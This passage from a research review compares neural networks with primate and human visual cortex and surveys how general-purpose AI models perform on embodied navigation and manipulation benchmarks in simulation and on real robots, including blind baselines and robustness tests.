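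The networks also differed in many ways besides accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that, with more computing power, the match to neurons levelled off but did not fall. Small differences in training settings, like those that affected the transfer results of Kornblith and colleagues, may therefore explain part of the decline. But Gokce and Schrimpf did not train the most accurate recent models, such as EVA-02, so the match may level off first and fall later. Either way, higher ImageNet accuracy no longer brings a better model of IT.

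The networks' pattern of mistakes kept getting closer to that of primates, but very slowly. Halving the remaining difference takes about 100,000 times as much computing, according to Gokce and Schrimpf's formula.

Another objection is to the use of still pictures and passive viewing. A still picture shown for a tenth of a second suits the study of recognition at a glance, but it leaves out movement and any purpose for looking. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, question the field's reliance on passive viewing and report that networks match IT less well when the animal has a task to perform. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* suggests that researchers have underestimated how strongly the brain represents the meaning of actions because they used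 still images.

The fitting step may also make it too easy for a model to score well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that networks of very different designs predicted the brain equally well once trained and fitted. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, recommend comparing each model's score with how well one animal's brain predicts another's. On the classic IT recordings, models already reach about 90% of that level, which leaves little room to tell the best ones apart.

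*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results of comparing networks with brains depend heavily on the measure used. The study compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. The scans covered regions on both the ventral and dorsal routes. With fitted weights, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region.

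They also used representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitted weights. It measures how much the brain's responses to each pair of videos differ, then checks whether the network's responses differ for the same pairs. By this measure, the networks matched the brain less closely than another brain did.

Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter requirement. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well and other regions less well, and this pattern is similar across people. A good model of V1 should reproduce it. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on video without labels, had the highest overall scores on both ordinary measures but failed this test for most regions.

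### How brains represent ways of moving

IT belongs to the ventral route, so a good match to it reveals little about the information people use to move around. Bartnik, Groen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior, brains, and deep neural networks*, looked for that information directly. They scanned people's brains while showing them photographs of indoor and outdoor places, and asked annotators which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, each place allowed. A lake and an indoor pool have different names and surroundings, but both allow swimming.

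In scene-responsive parts of the visual cortex, places that allowed similar movements produced similar activity. Objects, surface materials and scene type did not explain this similarity, and it did not depend on what people were doing in the scanner. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes, or on various other visual tasks, matched the movements a place allows (its affordances) less well than they matched objects. Training networks on affordance labels brought them closer to people's judgements, but none fully matched those judgements.

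The finding helps to settle a disagreement. In an earlier conference abstract, Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues noted that some studies had found affordances represented in these scene regions, while another, by Groen herself, had not. The results may depend on the range of places and movements that researchers choose.

Other studies have added movement and timing. In *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area*, Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2025) used films instead of photographs and found information about both which way a person could walk and how the viewer was moving in a scene region towards the back of the brain. *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* reports that information about possible routes appears early and is strongest in the dorsal part of the early visual cortex. This fits Gibson's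 view that people can see what a place affords without classifying it first, although early brain activity doesn't show what a person has noticed.

In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen argues that machines also need to understand what a thing or place can be used for, and gives the example of a self-driving car that must tell a bike path from a driveway. Her study is a reason to test for this knowledge, but it doesn't show that current encoders would fail at the task. An encoder may organise scenes differently from a brain and still give a policy enough information to find the door.

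Vision networks also match some of the brain's responses to layout. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared networks with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of scenes. The networks matched two routes in the brain, one that represents layout and surroundings and another that represents people and animals.

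### Whether other training goals give a better match

Training on the meaning of images still seems to help networks match parts of the ventral stream. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many different tasks and found that V4 is specialized towards semantic ones. But a network can now match the brain well without training on labels. In the comparison by Höfling and colleagues, the best networks included V-JEPA 2, CLIP, and a network trained to infer the 3D structure of a scene. In many regions, several networks effectively tied.

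The dorsal route provides better evidence for a goal related to action. In 2021 Patrick Mineault and colleagues trained a network to estimate a simulated agent's own movement from the agent's view of its environment. The network accounted well for recordings from neurons on the monkey's dorsal route, while networks trained to recognise actions in videos did not. It had no control over the images it learned from, so an encoder may need to learn about movement but not to choose its movements.

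Training a model to act doesn't always make its internal activity more like the brain's. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) used brain data from 32 people playing video games. The researchers used a vision-language model's internal activity to identify which of six actions a player was mostly taking, with 34.2% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy was 36.2% with a model tuned for action, which they did not consider a reliable advantage. These figures are for identifying the players' actions, so they don't measure how well either model could play.

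### Raising a chick and a simulated agent alike

Networks and animals usually learn from very different images, so it is hard to tell whether they differ in how they learn or in what they have seen. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by giving both the same surroundings. Their test is a small, practical version of the embodied Turing test that Zador and colleagues proposed.

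The chicks hatched in darkness, then lived alone in chambers with a screen at each end. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth, showing a 60-degree range of views. Newborn chicks normally imprint on something they see early in life, which means they become attached to it and stay close to it. In the second week, the researchers showed the familiar object on one screen and a new object on the other, and measured where each chick spent its time.

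On most trials, the familiar object appeared from an angle the chick had never seen. The new object was the same size and colour and appeared from a familiar angle, so pixel by pixel it usually looked more like what the chick remembered. To choose correctly, the chick had to recognise the familiar object despite the new angle.

Pak and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained 312 agents in it. Each agent received small images from a camera on its head and could move forward or back, turn, or stay still. The agents earned rewards only for seeing things that were new to their networks or hard for those networks to predict, and none for approaching the object. After a million steps, the researchers stopped the learning and gave the agents the tests the chicks had taken.

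| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the new object, which suggests that they were responding to how closely it resembled the old view. But it is unclear how much their vision contributed to these results. An agent that recognises an object may have no reason to stay near it, especially if its rewards come from novelty. Pak and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar encoders learned to recognise objects from new angles in these surroundings. The agents' encoders also had only two layers, so the results are weak evidence about current encoders.

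The chick test measures object recognition, as classification benchmarks do, but the chick answers by walking to a screen. Putting a model in a body therefore doesn't necessarily test a different visual ability. It does add other ways to fail, because an agent that recognizes the object may still fail if it isn't motivated to approach it or can't reach it.

### Mouse vision in a maze

Aran Nayebi and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of network as models of mouse vision. One kind was trained to classify objects. The other was trained by a contrastive method, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The contrastive networks were much better at predicting activity in the mouse visual cortex. In primates, the two kinds had done about equally well, so which training goal looks most brain-like depends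 partly on the animal. Feather and colleagues, who include Nayebi, report that models of the mouse visual cortex predict its activity nearly 90% as well as one mouse's brain predicts another's.

The researchers then used the networks as the visual system of a simulated rodent that earned rewards for navigating a maze. The contrastive training that had given a better match to the mouse brain also gave better results in the maze. This is a fairer test of vision than comparing a whole agent with a chick, because the simulated animal stays the same when the network changes.

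In this case, greater similarity to a brain accompanied better navigation but didn't necessarily cause it. Contrastive training may simply produce features that are useful for many tasks, including predicting neural activity and navigating a maze.

### Likeness and competence

Schrimpf and colleagues described Brain-Score as a benchmark for the brain sciences and did not claim that it would lead to better models for machine learning. Höfling and colleagues distinguished a tool that predicts brain activity from a model that works as the brain does, and either one could be bad at controlling a robot.

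The rankings can differ sharply. CLIP was among the networks that best matched the visual cortex in the videos study, but came last of 20 encoders on the kitchen tasks in HIVE-Bench. The videos study also included 26 networks from the collection that Sax and colleagues had used. Some of these had helped agents explore buildings and find a crate, but all 26 matched the brain less well than the other networks did. A low brain score is therefore a poor reason to reject an encoder for a robot. These results don't show that likeness to a brain makes an encoder worse for action, because the studies used different tasks and sometimes different versions of a network.

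Differences from human vision can be useful. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar strategies of accurate networks may help analyse medical images. A network that detects disease from a texture doctors overlook would be a better diagnostic tool, even though it would be a worse model of human sight. A network that relied on a hospital's watermark would fail on images from other hospitals, and testing it on those images would reveal the fault more directly than comparing it with a brain.

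## How current models perform in simulation and on real robots

In the comparisons of encoders, each encoder fed a policy trained to control a particular robot. In 2026, vision-language models began to receive the camera images, choose a movement and send the command themselves, usually without any training for the robot they control. They now have the highest scores on many simulated navigation and manipulation benchmarks, but on real robots they do very well at some tasks and fail completely at others.

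### One camera and four actions

In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models as little help as possible. The study first appeared in July 2026, and its current version covers 14 models on six benchmarks, with 100 trials per benchmark. Each model has two commands. One returns a colour image from a forward-facing camera, and the other carries out a short series of moves (forward, left, right or stop). The move command returns no image and doesn't report collisions, so a model can find out that it has walked into a wall only by requesting another image. It has no map, depth reading or position sensor. In tasks that involve finding objects or answering questions, it can also tilt the camera up and down.

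R2R-CE uses R2R's written routes without the fixed points, so the agent has to walk the whole way in small steps. RxR-CE is closely related to the RxR-Habitat challenge, whose 2022 winner succeeded on 45.8% of the routes. The table shows success rates for five of the six benchmarks and the share of questions answered correctly for HM-EQA.

| Benchmark | Best general-purpose model | Human tester | Best system trained for navigation |
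|---|---|---|---|
| Following routes, R2R-CE | 83.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 94% | 77.4% |
| Following routes, RxR-CE | 89% (GPT-6 Astra) | 83% | 76.5% |
| Finding an object, HM3D v2 | 91% (GPT-6 Astra) | 89% | 83.0% |
| Finding an object, MP3D | 69% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 71% | 58.9% |
| Answering questions, HM-EQA | 81% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 87% | 76.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.3% on R2R-CE, just behind the leader. The systems in the last column ran on the full test sets under their own conditions, so small gaps between them and the general-purpose models mean little. The human scores come from one person, who had the same images and moves as the models. With 100 trials, chance typically moves a rate near 85% by three or four percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's six-point lead on RxR-CE is therefore weak evidence that it follows routes better than people, while the 11-point gap on R2R-CE is more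 likely to be real.

The scoring rule causes some of the failures to find an object. The agent has to stop within a metre of a viewpoint that the benchmark's makers marked for the object, and they didn't mark every object. In more than half of Claude Opus 5.5's 63 failed searches, the target was in view when the model stopped. If a visible target counted as a success, the model's score on MP3D would rise from 69% to 88%, and the tester's from 71% to 85%. But that rule would be too generous for a robot that has to reach the object, since a chair can be visible from across a room.

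### A ready-made list of moves

Zhou and colleagues also changed how the models move on R2R-CE. A separate network, trained for this purpose, uses a view of the full surroundings to propose several places the agent could walk to. The model then only has to pick one.

| Model | Success with four actions | Success with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 59% |
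| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 81% |

The network takes over finding free floor and steering towards it, and it has a wider view than the forward camera. The model still has to match the instruction to the scene. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, could evidently do this fairly often, so its 5% score with four actions came largely from trouble getting around rather than an inability to recognise the sofas and doors in the instructions.

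The strongest models barely improved when they had to use the list, but some did improve when it was optional. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 70.7% to 78% when it could use either the list or the four actions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88%, the study's highest score on R2R-CE, when it also had a program that builds a map from colour and depth images.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. In two existing systems, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, a fixed procedure determines when to consult the model and how to use its answer. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82.3% of routes when it directed the trial itself, but on only 65% and 69% of the same routes inside these systems. GPT-5.5, a weaker model, did slightly better inside the fixed systems than on its own. We therefore can't judge how well a model sees from a single R2R-CE score, because the same model can score 65% or 88% in different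 systems.

### GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks, most of them for manipulation. Robot policies usually learn from a benchmark's demonstrations, so the researchers let the model use them too, without changing its weights:

1. Before the test, the model studies recordings of successful trials. It writes notes, saves example movements and images, and programs small tools for itself.
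2. The researchers freeze this material, and the model starts every test trial with the same copy and no memory of other trials.
3. If the model hasn't succeeded by the benchmark's normal step limit, the trial continues from the same point, up to ten times the limit.

The table gives success rates on nine of the benchmarks. The two columns for GPT-6 Astra come from the same trials, except for BEHAVIOR, which the researchers ran only to its normal limit because that limit is already long.

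| Benchmark | Tasks | Best earlier result | GPT-6 Astra, normal limit | GPT-6 Astra, tenfold limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Tabletop tasks, altered to catch memorised solutions | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Long chains of tabletop tasks | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| SIMPLE | Moving and handling objects with a humanoid | 92.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| DexJoCo | Tool use with dexterous hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
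| RoboLab | Tabletop tasks without demonstrations | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| RoboDojo | Precise or long tasks with two arms | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex | Tasks for two dexterous hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR | Household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% | |
| LHPR-VLN | Navigation in several stages | 5.3% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

The model also succeeded in every trial of a third LIBERO benchmark. At the normal limit, it followed 80% of the R2R-CE routes and 82% of the RxR-CE routes, roughly matching the 75.7% and 89% that Zhou and colleagues measured.

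The earlier systems ran under the normal limit, so the last column isn't a fair comparison with them. At the normal limit, GPT-6 Astra had no real lead on Bench2Dex and was slightly behind on RoboDojo. It gained so much from extra steps because it often detects a failed attempt and tries something else. When folding a pair of glasses in a DexJoCo task, for example, it switched to approaching them from the side, tested its grip with a small lift, and finished after the normal limit had passed.

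The limit counts only steps of movement, because the simulator pauses while the model computes. RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. With the tenfold limit, the average trial took more than three hours.

Demonstrations helped most when they closely matched the test. On four of SIMPLE's tasks, success at the normal limit rose from 70.8% without demonstrations to 90.8% with them. Eight of RoboDojo's tasks have no demonstrations, so the model was given recordings of the other tasks beforehand. It succeeded in 15% of trials on these eight tasks, compared with 29% for a version given no recordings. The 15% comes from only 40 trials, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the recordings of other tasks helped.

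LIBERO's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence about vision than they look. On LIBERO-Ultra-Long, the model received the positions of the objects as well as images. On LIBERO-PRO, it did not receive these positions, but it had a tool that converts a chosen pixel into a position in the scene, so it did not have to judge distances entirely by itself. RoboDojo provided neither object positions nor depth, which makes it a harder test of vision.

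BEHAVIOR and LHPR-VLN show how much harder long tasks are. Cai and colleagues ran each of BEHAVIOR's 100 challenge activities once, and the model completed 37. It specified where each hand should go, and a standard program calculated the angles of the arm joints. With an earlier set of commands, which required the model to specify those angles itself, it had completed only 1%. Scores on LHPR-VLN barely improved with ten times as many steps. Some agents got stuck on the way to an intermediate destination, lost track of their plan and wandered.

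### On real robots

Cai and colleagues then connected GPT-6 Astra to eight real robots, including single arms, a pair of arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid. The model received no demonstrations this time, only written information about each robot and sometimes advice about the task, such as where to grip an object. Trials normally lasted up to 60 minutes, and a person judged the results.

| Task | Successes |
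|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, one robot | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, three robots | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, so 11 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%, and 17 successes in 18 trials are compatible with a rate as low as 73%. But the difference between the two tasks is far too large to be due to chance. A grip that is a few millimetres off still works for a rigid block but usually not for a plug.

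Extra attempts also help less on a real robot. When a gripper presses too hard on the table, the controller stops the arm, which usually ends the trial. An overheated torso motor ended both of one robot's attempts to collect flowers. On the humanoid, the model's computation took up about 90% of each run, and one manipulation trial took over an hour.

Zhou and colleagues ran 31 trials with a robot dog, using the same camera view and four actions as in simulation. The model could find the right person by their white shoes and complete some return trips. It also turned too early in a doorway and wedged the dog's rear, which was out of the camera's view. When the dog turned less than the model had commanded, the reply to the model didn't indicate this, and the model sometimes continued in the wrong direction.

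### Seeing into the vase

One task on the real robots was to put a flower in a vase. The gripper holds the stem upright from above, so the camera on its wrist can't see the mouth of the vase below the flower. A single-armed robot had no other close-up view, so the model never saw the opening during the attempt, and the flower fell beside the vase.

On a robot with two arms, the camera on the arm holding the flower had the same problem. But GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera showed the mouth of the vase, then used that view to insert the flower. Nobody had demonstrated this to the model. Cai and colleagues note that such demonstrations are rare because people who steer a robot by hand usually watch the scene directly and have no reason to move a camera to get a clear view.

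Advocates of active vision had this kind of behaviour in mind, but this is a single example. The two robots differed in more than the number of cameras, so we can't be sure the view determined the outcome.

*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a simulated robot test that differ only in how the model gets its views of the scene. In both, the model watches a video of the task, writes itself a summary, and then moves one or two arms by giving distances in millimetres and angles in degrees. In the standard version, it also chooses where to place a virtual camera, and each change of view uses up one of its permitted actions. In the passive version, it receives five fixed views each time.

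| Model | Chooses its views | Five fixed views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.1% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Doubao 2.1 | 15.0% | 5.4% |

Each figure comes from 280 trials, and all four models did much better when they could choose their own views. The difference was largest for placing objects. Qwen3.8-Max put a cube in a bowl in 85% of trials when it chose its views and in 5% with fixed views. In an earlier mapping challenge, robots that chose their own movements did slightly worse than robots on a fixed route, so current models seem to be much better than those robots at deciding where to look.

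The experiment doesn't show why choosing views helps. The advantage may come from closer images, since the models could zoom in or shift the camera slightly as well as use any of the five fixed views. Five images at once may also be harder to interpret than one. Either way, a passive test with preselected photographs would have seriously underestimated what these models can do.

Averaged over three runs of VABench, the best of the 12 models tested, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded in 53.9% of trials, and no model exceeded 22.2% on tasks for two arms. GPT-6 Astra was not tested. In a longer task that required putting five objects in a basket, Qwen3.8-Max placed 61 of 100 objects correctly over 20 trials but never placed all five in one trial. If each placement had an independent 61% chance of success, all five would succeed about 8% of the time, or once or twice in 20 trials. Zero is close enough to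 this that ordinary errors may explain it, without any special weakness in planning.

A model that navigates well may still be poor at manipulation. On R2R-CE, which tests navigation, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51.3% and Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.3%. On VABench, which tests manipulation, Claude scored 9.1% and Qwen scored 53.9%. Qwen's R2R-CE score is probably too low because technical faults caused many of its trials to time out, but those faults can't explain the gap on VABench.

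### Which failures are visual

Robots can fail for reasons that better vision wouldn't fix, but when Cai and colleagues examined videos and logs of GPT-6 Astra's failures, they found many in which the model had misjudged what the camera showed. In one task, the robot had to hang mugs on a stand. A mug's handle overlapped the peg in the head camera's image, and the model concluded that the mug was hanging there, but it ended up on the table. GPT-6 Astra had made much the same mistake with the letter T and the stop sign, when it treated an overlap in a photograph as alignment in space.

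The model also misjudges whether it has touched an object or finished a task. When it tried to pick up the mug again, it assumed that the fingers had touched the mug because they had closed, but they hadn't touched it. In a jigsaw task, it reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, although the simulator had not ended the trial. It kept correcting small gaps and pulled the pieces apart.

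Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness on VABench, where three people labelled the behaviour in each trial of one complete run. The three leading models located the right object every time, but correctly judged the relative positions of the robot and the object in only 70% to 79% of trials.

Other failures happened even though the model had interpreted the image correctly. Cai and colleagues built a simulated flat in which time keeps running while the model computes. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But its computation took so long that the burner went off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred.

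The model also has trouble with memory and planning. In the same flat, it opened the refrigerator to put milk away, started carrying fruit to the table, and left the door open for almost eight minutes. In a RoboDojo task, it put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then went back to adjust an earcup. It pulled the headphones off their stand and ran out of steps before it could hang them up again.

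Many failures are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 44 written routes on which Claude Opus 5.5 failed. In 15 it chose a wrong target or turning, in 15 it stopped in the wrong place, in seven it didn't finish searching, and in seven something blocked its way. A model helped with the sorting, and no person independently checked the results. The cause of a wrong turning is also unclear, since Claude may have misread the image, misunderstood the instruction, or lost track of how much of the route it had completed.

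Better-designed tasks could help separate these causes. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has robots solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving rings between pegs without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. The shortest solutions range from one to 31 moves, and separate versions change physical details such as how tightly the rings fit. If a model places rings reliably but breaks the rules halfway through a long solution, the problem is more likely to be planning than vision. If it fails with a single ring on a tight peg, planning is an unlikely cause.

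### How well simulation predicts reality

Simulated scores are useful for choosing a model only if models that do better in simulation also tend to do better on a robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested this for point-goal navigation by running nine agents in a laboratory and in a virtual copy built from a scan of it. With the simulator settings from the 2019 Habitat challenge, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

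The main reason was that simulated agents slid along a wall when they walked into it. They had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but a real robot stops when it hits a wall. After Kadian and colleagues changed settings such as this one, the correlation rose to 0.84. Results in a simulator can therefore become much better predictors of results on real robots even if the simulator's images don't improve.

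In other cases, models fail on real robots because real images look too different from simulated ones. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022), a single network that turned images directly into movements succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but 23% of the time in six unfamiliar homes. A modular system succeeded in 90% of the real trials. Training on labelled photographs made this system more reliable, because it used an object detector trained on them to map where things were, and the part trained in simulation worked from that map.

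SimplerEnv was designed to remove both kinds of difference for manipulation. It puts photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects and uses a simulated arm adjusted to respond to commands as the real one does. Policies trained on data from real robots ranked in much the same order in this simulation as in reality. According to Cai and colleagues, researchers have shown such agreement for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, but not for long household activities. There is therefore less evidence that BEHAVIOR scores predict how a robot would perform in a real home.

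GPT-6 Astra's results fit this pattern. It handled rigid objects about as well on real robots as in simulation. But it plugged in a charger in all five RoboDojo simulator trials with the tenfold limit, and failed all 11 plug insertions on real robots. A perfect simulated score on a precise task can therefore be a poor guide to real performance. We can't attribute the whole gap to the simulator, because the simulated trials also had demonstrations, extra steps and a different robot.

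Researchers can also rank policies on real robots. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. Each time, an evaluator ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, then said which did better. The researchers combined more than 600 such comparisons into a ranking of seven policies, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. They found this ranking more accurate than one from a conventional test at a single site.

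This method covers far more variety than a fixed set of tasks, and it is hard to tune a policy for a test invented on the day. But a ranking only compares policies, so the best one could still fail most of the time. The method also takes a lot of robot time. If each attempt took an hour, as GPT-6 Astra's did on the humanoid, 600 comparisons of two attempts each would take about 1,200 hours.

### General-purpose models in the lead

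The models that now lead on many of these benchmarks learned mainly from text and images, which is evidence against the strong claim that a system must learn to see by acting. This result extends what Majumdar and colleagues found with encoders trained on recorded images, because in several of these tests no part of the system had learned from demonstrations on the robot.

The evidence is not conclusive, because developers don't disclose all their training data. Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the models had trained on the benchmarks. The training data may also include recordings from robots, games or simulators. Developers also train such models to carry out tasks with software, which is a form of acting without a body.

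The new leading models' results also add little support for classification as a test. These models recognise objects very well, but so do weaker models that fail the tasks. They differ from the weaker models in having better spatial judgement, better planning and an ability to notice mistakes, but these studies don't show how much each contributes.

Training on robot data is still useful. On RoboDojo, π0.5, a policy trained on robot demonstrations, succeeded in 6.9% of trials by itself. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 29.7% after studying the demonstrations. When π0.5 proposed each movement and GPT-6 Astra accepted, changed or rejected it, the success rate rose to 54.2% within the normal step limit. GPT-6 Astra evidently corrected many of the policy's mistakes, but the policy also supplied something that GPT-6 Astra couldn't get from studying the demonstrations alone.

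## Whether an embodied score measures vision

On the same RoboDojo tasks, π0.5 and GPT-6 Astra together succeeded far more often than either did alone. Sceptics of embodied tests can cite results like this as evidence that the scores depend on more than vision. A robot also needs planning, memory, motor control, a suitable set of commands, enough time and some luck. When a robot fails to hang a mug on a peg, the score doesn't show whether it misjudged the peg's position or saw the peg correctly and missed. It may also succeed while seeing very little if the peg is where it always was in training.

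Researchers can find out how little sight a task needs by taking the images away.

### Agents that navigate blind

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained point-goal agents that had no camera. At each step, the agents received only the target's coordinates and their own exact position and heading. They reached the target in 95.1% of trials in houses they had never visited. An agent with a depth camera, which another group had trained on more houses, reached it in 94.0%.

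The blind agents spent most of their time following walls. They had no touch sensor, but they could detect collisions with their position sensor, because an agent that tries to move forward and stays where it is must have hit something. A linear classifier could predict with 98% accuracy, from the numbers in an agent's memory, whether the last move had ended in a collision. The agents also relied on memory to navigate, and their success fell almost to zero when Wijmans and colleagues removed it.

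The agent with the depth camera took shorter routes than the blind agents because it could head for a doorway without feeling its way along the wall. Its SPL was 0.83, compared with 0.63 for the blind agents. But 0.63 is above the 0.5 that Anderson and colleagues considered good in an unfamiliar building, so an SPL of 0.7 on this task would be much weaker evidence of vision than it seems.

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, ran a similar test on tasks that involve language. They kept the design of each published model but replaced one of its inputs with zeros. In unfamiliar houses, the complete R2R agent succeeded on 19.6% of the written routes, and the agent without images on 22.1%. The blind agent could still follow instructions such as "turn right", and the simulator gave it a list of the moves available at each point, which indicated when a wall was in the way.

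The result reversed when Thomason and colleagues changed the training method, so whether R2R seemed to need vision depended on how the agents had learned. At first, the agents had practised only along the correct routes. With the other method, each agent followed its own choices, including the wrong ones, and learned what it should have done from wherever it ended up. The complete agent then succeeded on 21.8% of routes and the blind one on 13.9%.

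These agents were weak by current standards. The best general-purpose models now complete more than 80% of R2R-CE's routes, and they may also complete some of them from the instructions alone. Running the same models with black images would test this.

### Questions and plugs

Embodied question answering had a worse problem. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) describes a program that answers each question without seeing the building, by giving the most common answer to that question in the training set. It was right 48.5% of the time. The best agent that walked through the building was right 53.6% of the time when it started ten steps from the object, but only 44.3% when it started 50 steps away.

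The lookup works because all but six of the 933 test questions appear in the training set and the answers are predictable. About half of the bathtubs are grey, for example. A model that received the last five views along a perfect route scored only 55.9%, so seeing the object added about seven points on this dataset.

*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) defends the task by pointing out that a question-only model has no information about where to go, while the other agents navigate much better than chance. Scoring the route as well as the answer therefore reveals the difference. Designers can also build the scenes so that guessing from the question doesn't help. The designers of IQUAD, a similar set of questions about simulated rooms, did this by placing objects at random. Thomason and colleagues found that a model given only the IQUAD question scored 41.7%, no better than always giving the most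 common answer. A model also given a map of the objects scored 88.3%. The map was exact, so the 88.3% doesn't measure vision, but the gap between the two scores does show that random placement had stopped models from succeeding by guessing.

Robots can also handle objects without vision. *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) reports that a policy learned to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts using only the sensors in the robot's joints. The policy searches for the hole by contact, so it takes longer to insert a peg than a policy with vision. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid that finds a suitcase and lifts it by the handle without using cameras.

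If a robot can do similar work by touch alone, GPT-6 Astra's 11 failures to insert a plug on real robots may be due as much to poor use of contact as to poor vision.

### High scores that fell when the scene changed

LIBERO is the most widely used benchmark for policies that turn images and instructions into movements. By 2025, many policies scored above 90% on it. But LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks it trained on, with the objects shifted so slightly that a person would hardly notice. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. When they moved the objects in one set of tasks, two leading policies, OpenVLA and π0, fell to 0%, and the newer π0.5 fell to 38%.

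The robots' behaviour helps explain the numbers, because it shows that the policies had largely memorised a movement for each scene. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm fetched the dressing as usual.

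*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors one at a time and tested ten policies. The table gives success rates for four of the policies under five of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT normally has one camera facing the scene and another on the robot's wrist.

| Policy | No change | Scene camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | New lighting | New background | Objects moved or added |
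|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |

Moving the camera lowered the ten policies' scores by an average of 62 points. This looks like a weakness of vision, since the objects had not moved. But starting the arm in a new pose lowered the scores by 60 points, and better object recognition would not obviously have helped with that.

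One likely cause is that many policies also receive readings from the robot's joints and learn to replay movements from them. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) tested this on real robots by removing the readings and leaving only the cameras. Average success rose from 0% to 85% when the height of the set-up changed, and from 6% to 64% when horizontal positions changed. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) reports that policies with both kinds of input generally do worse than policies with images alone, though Liang and colleagues gained up to three points on HIVE-Bench by adding the robot's state. Still, a policy can fail in a new scene because it relies too heavily on inputs other than images.

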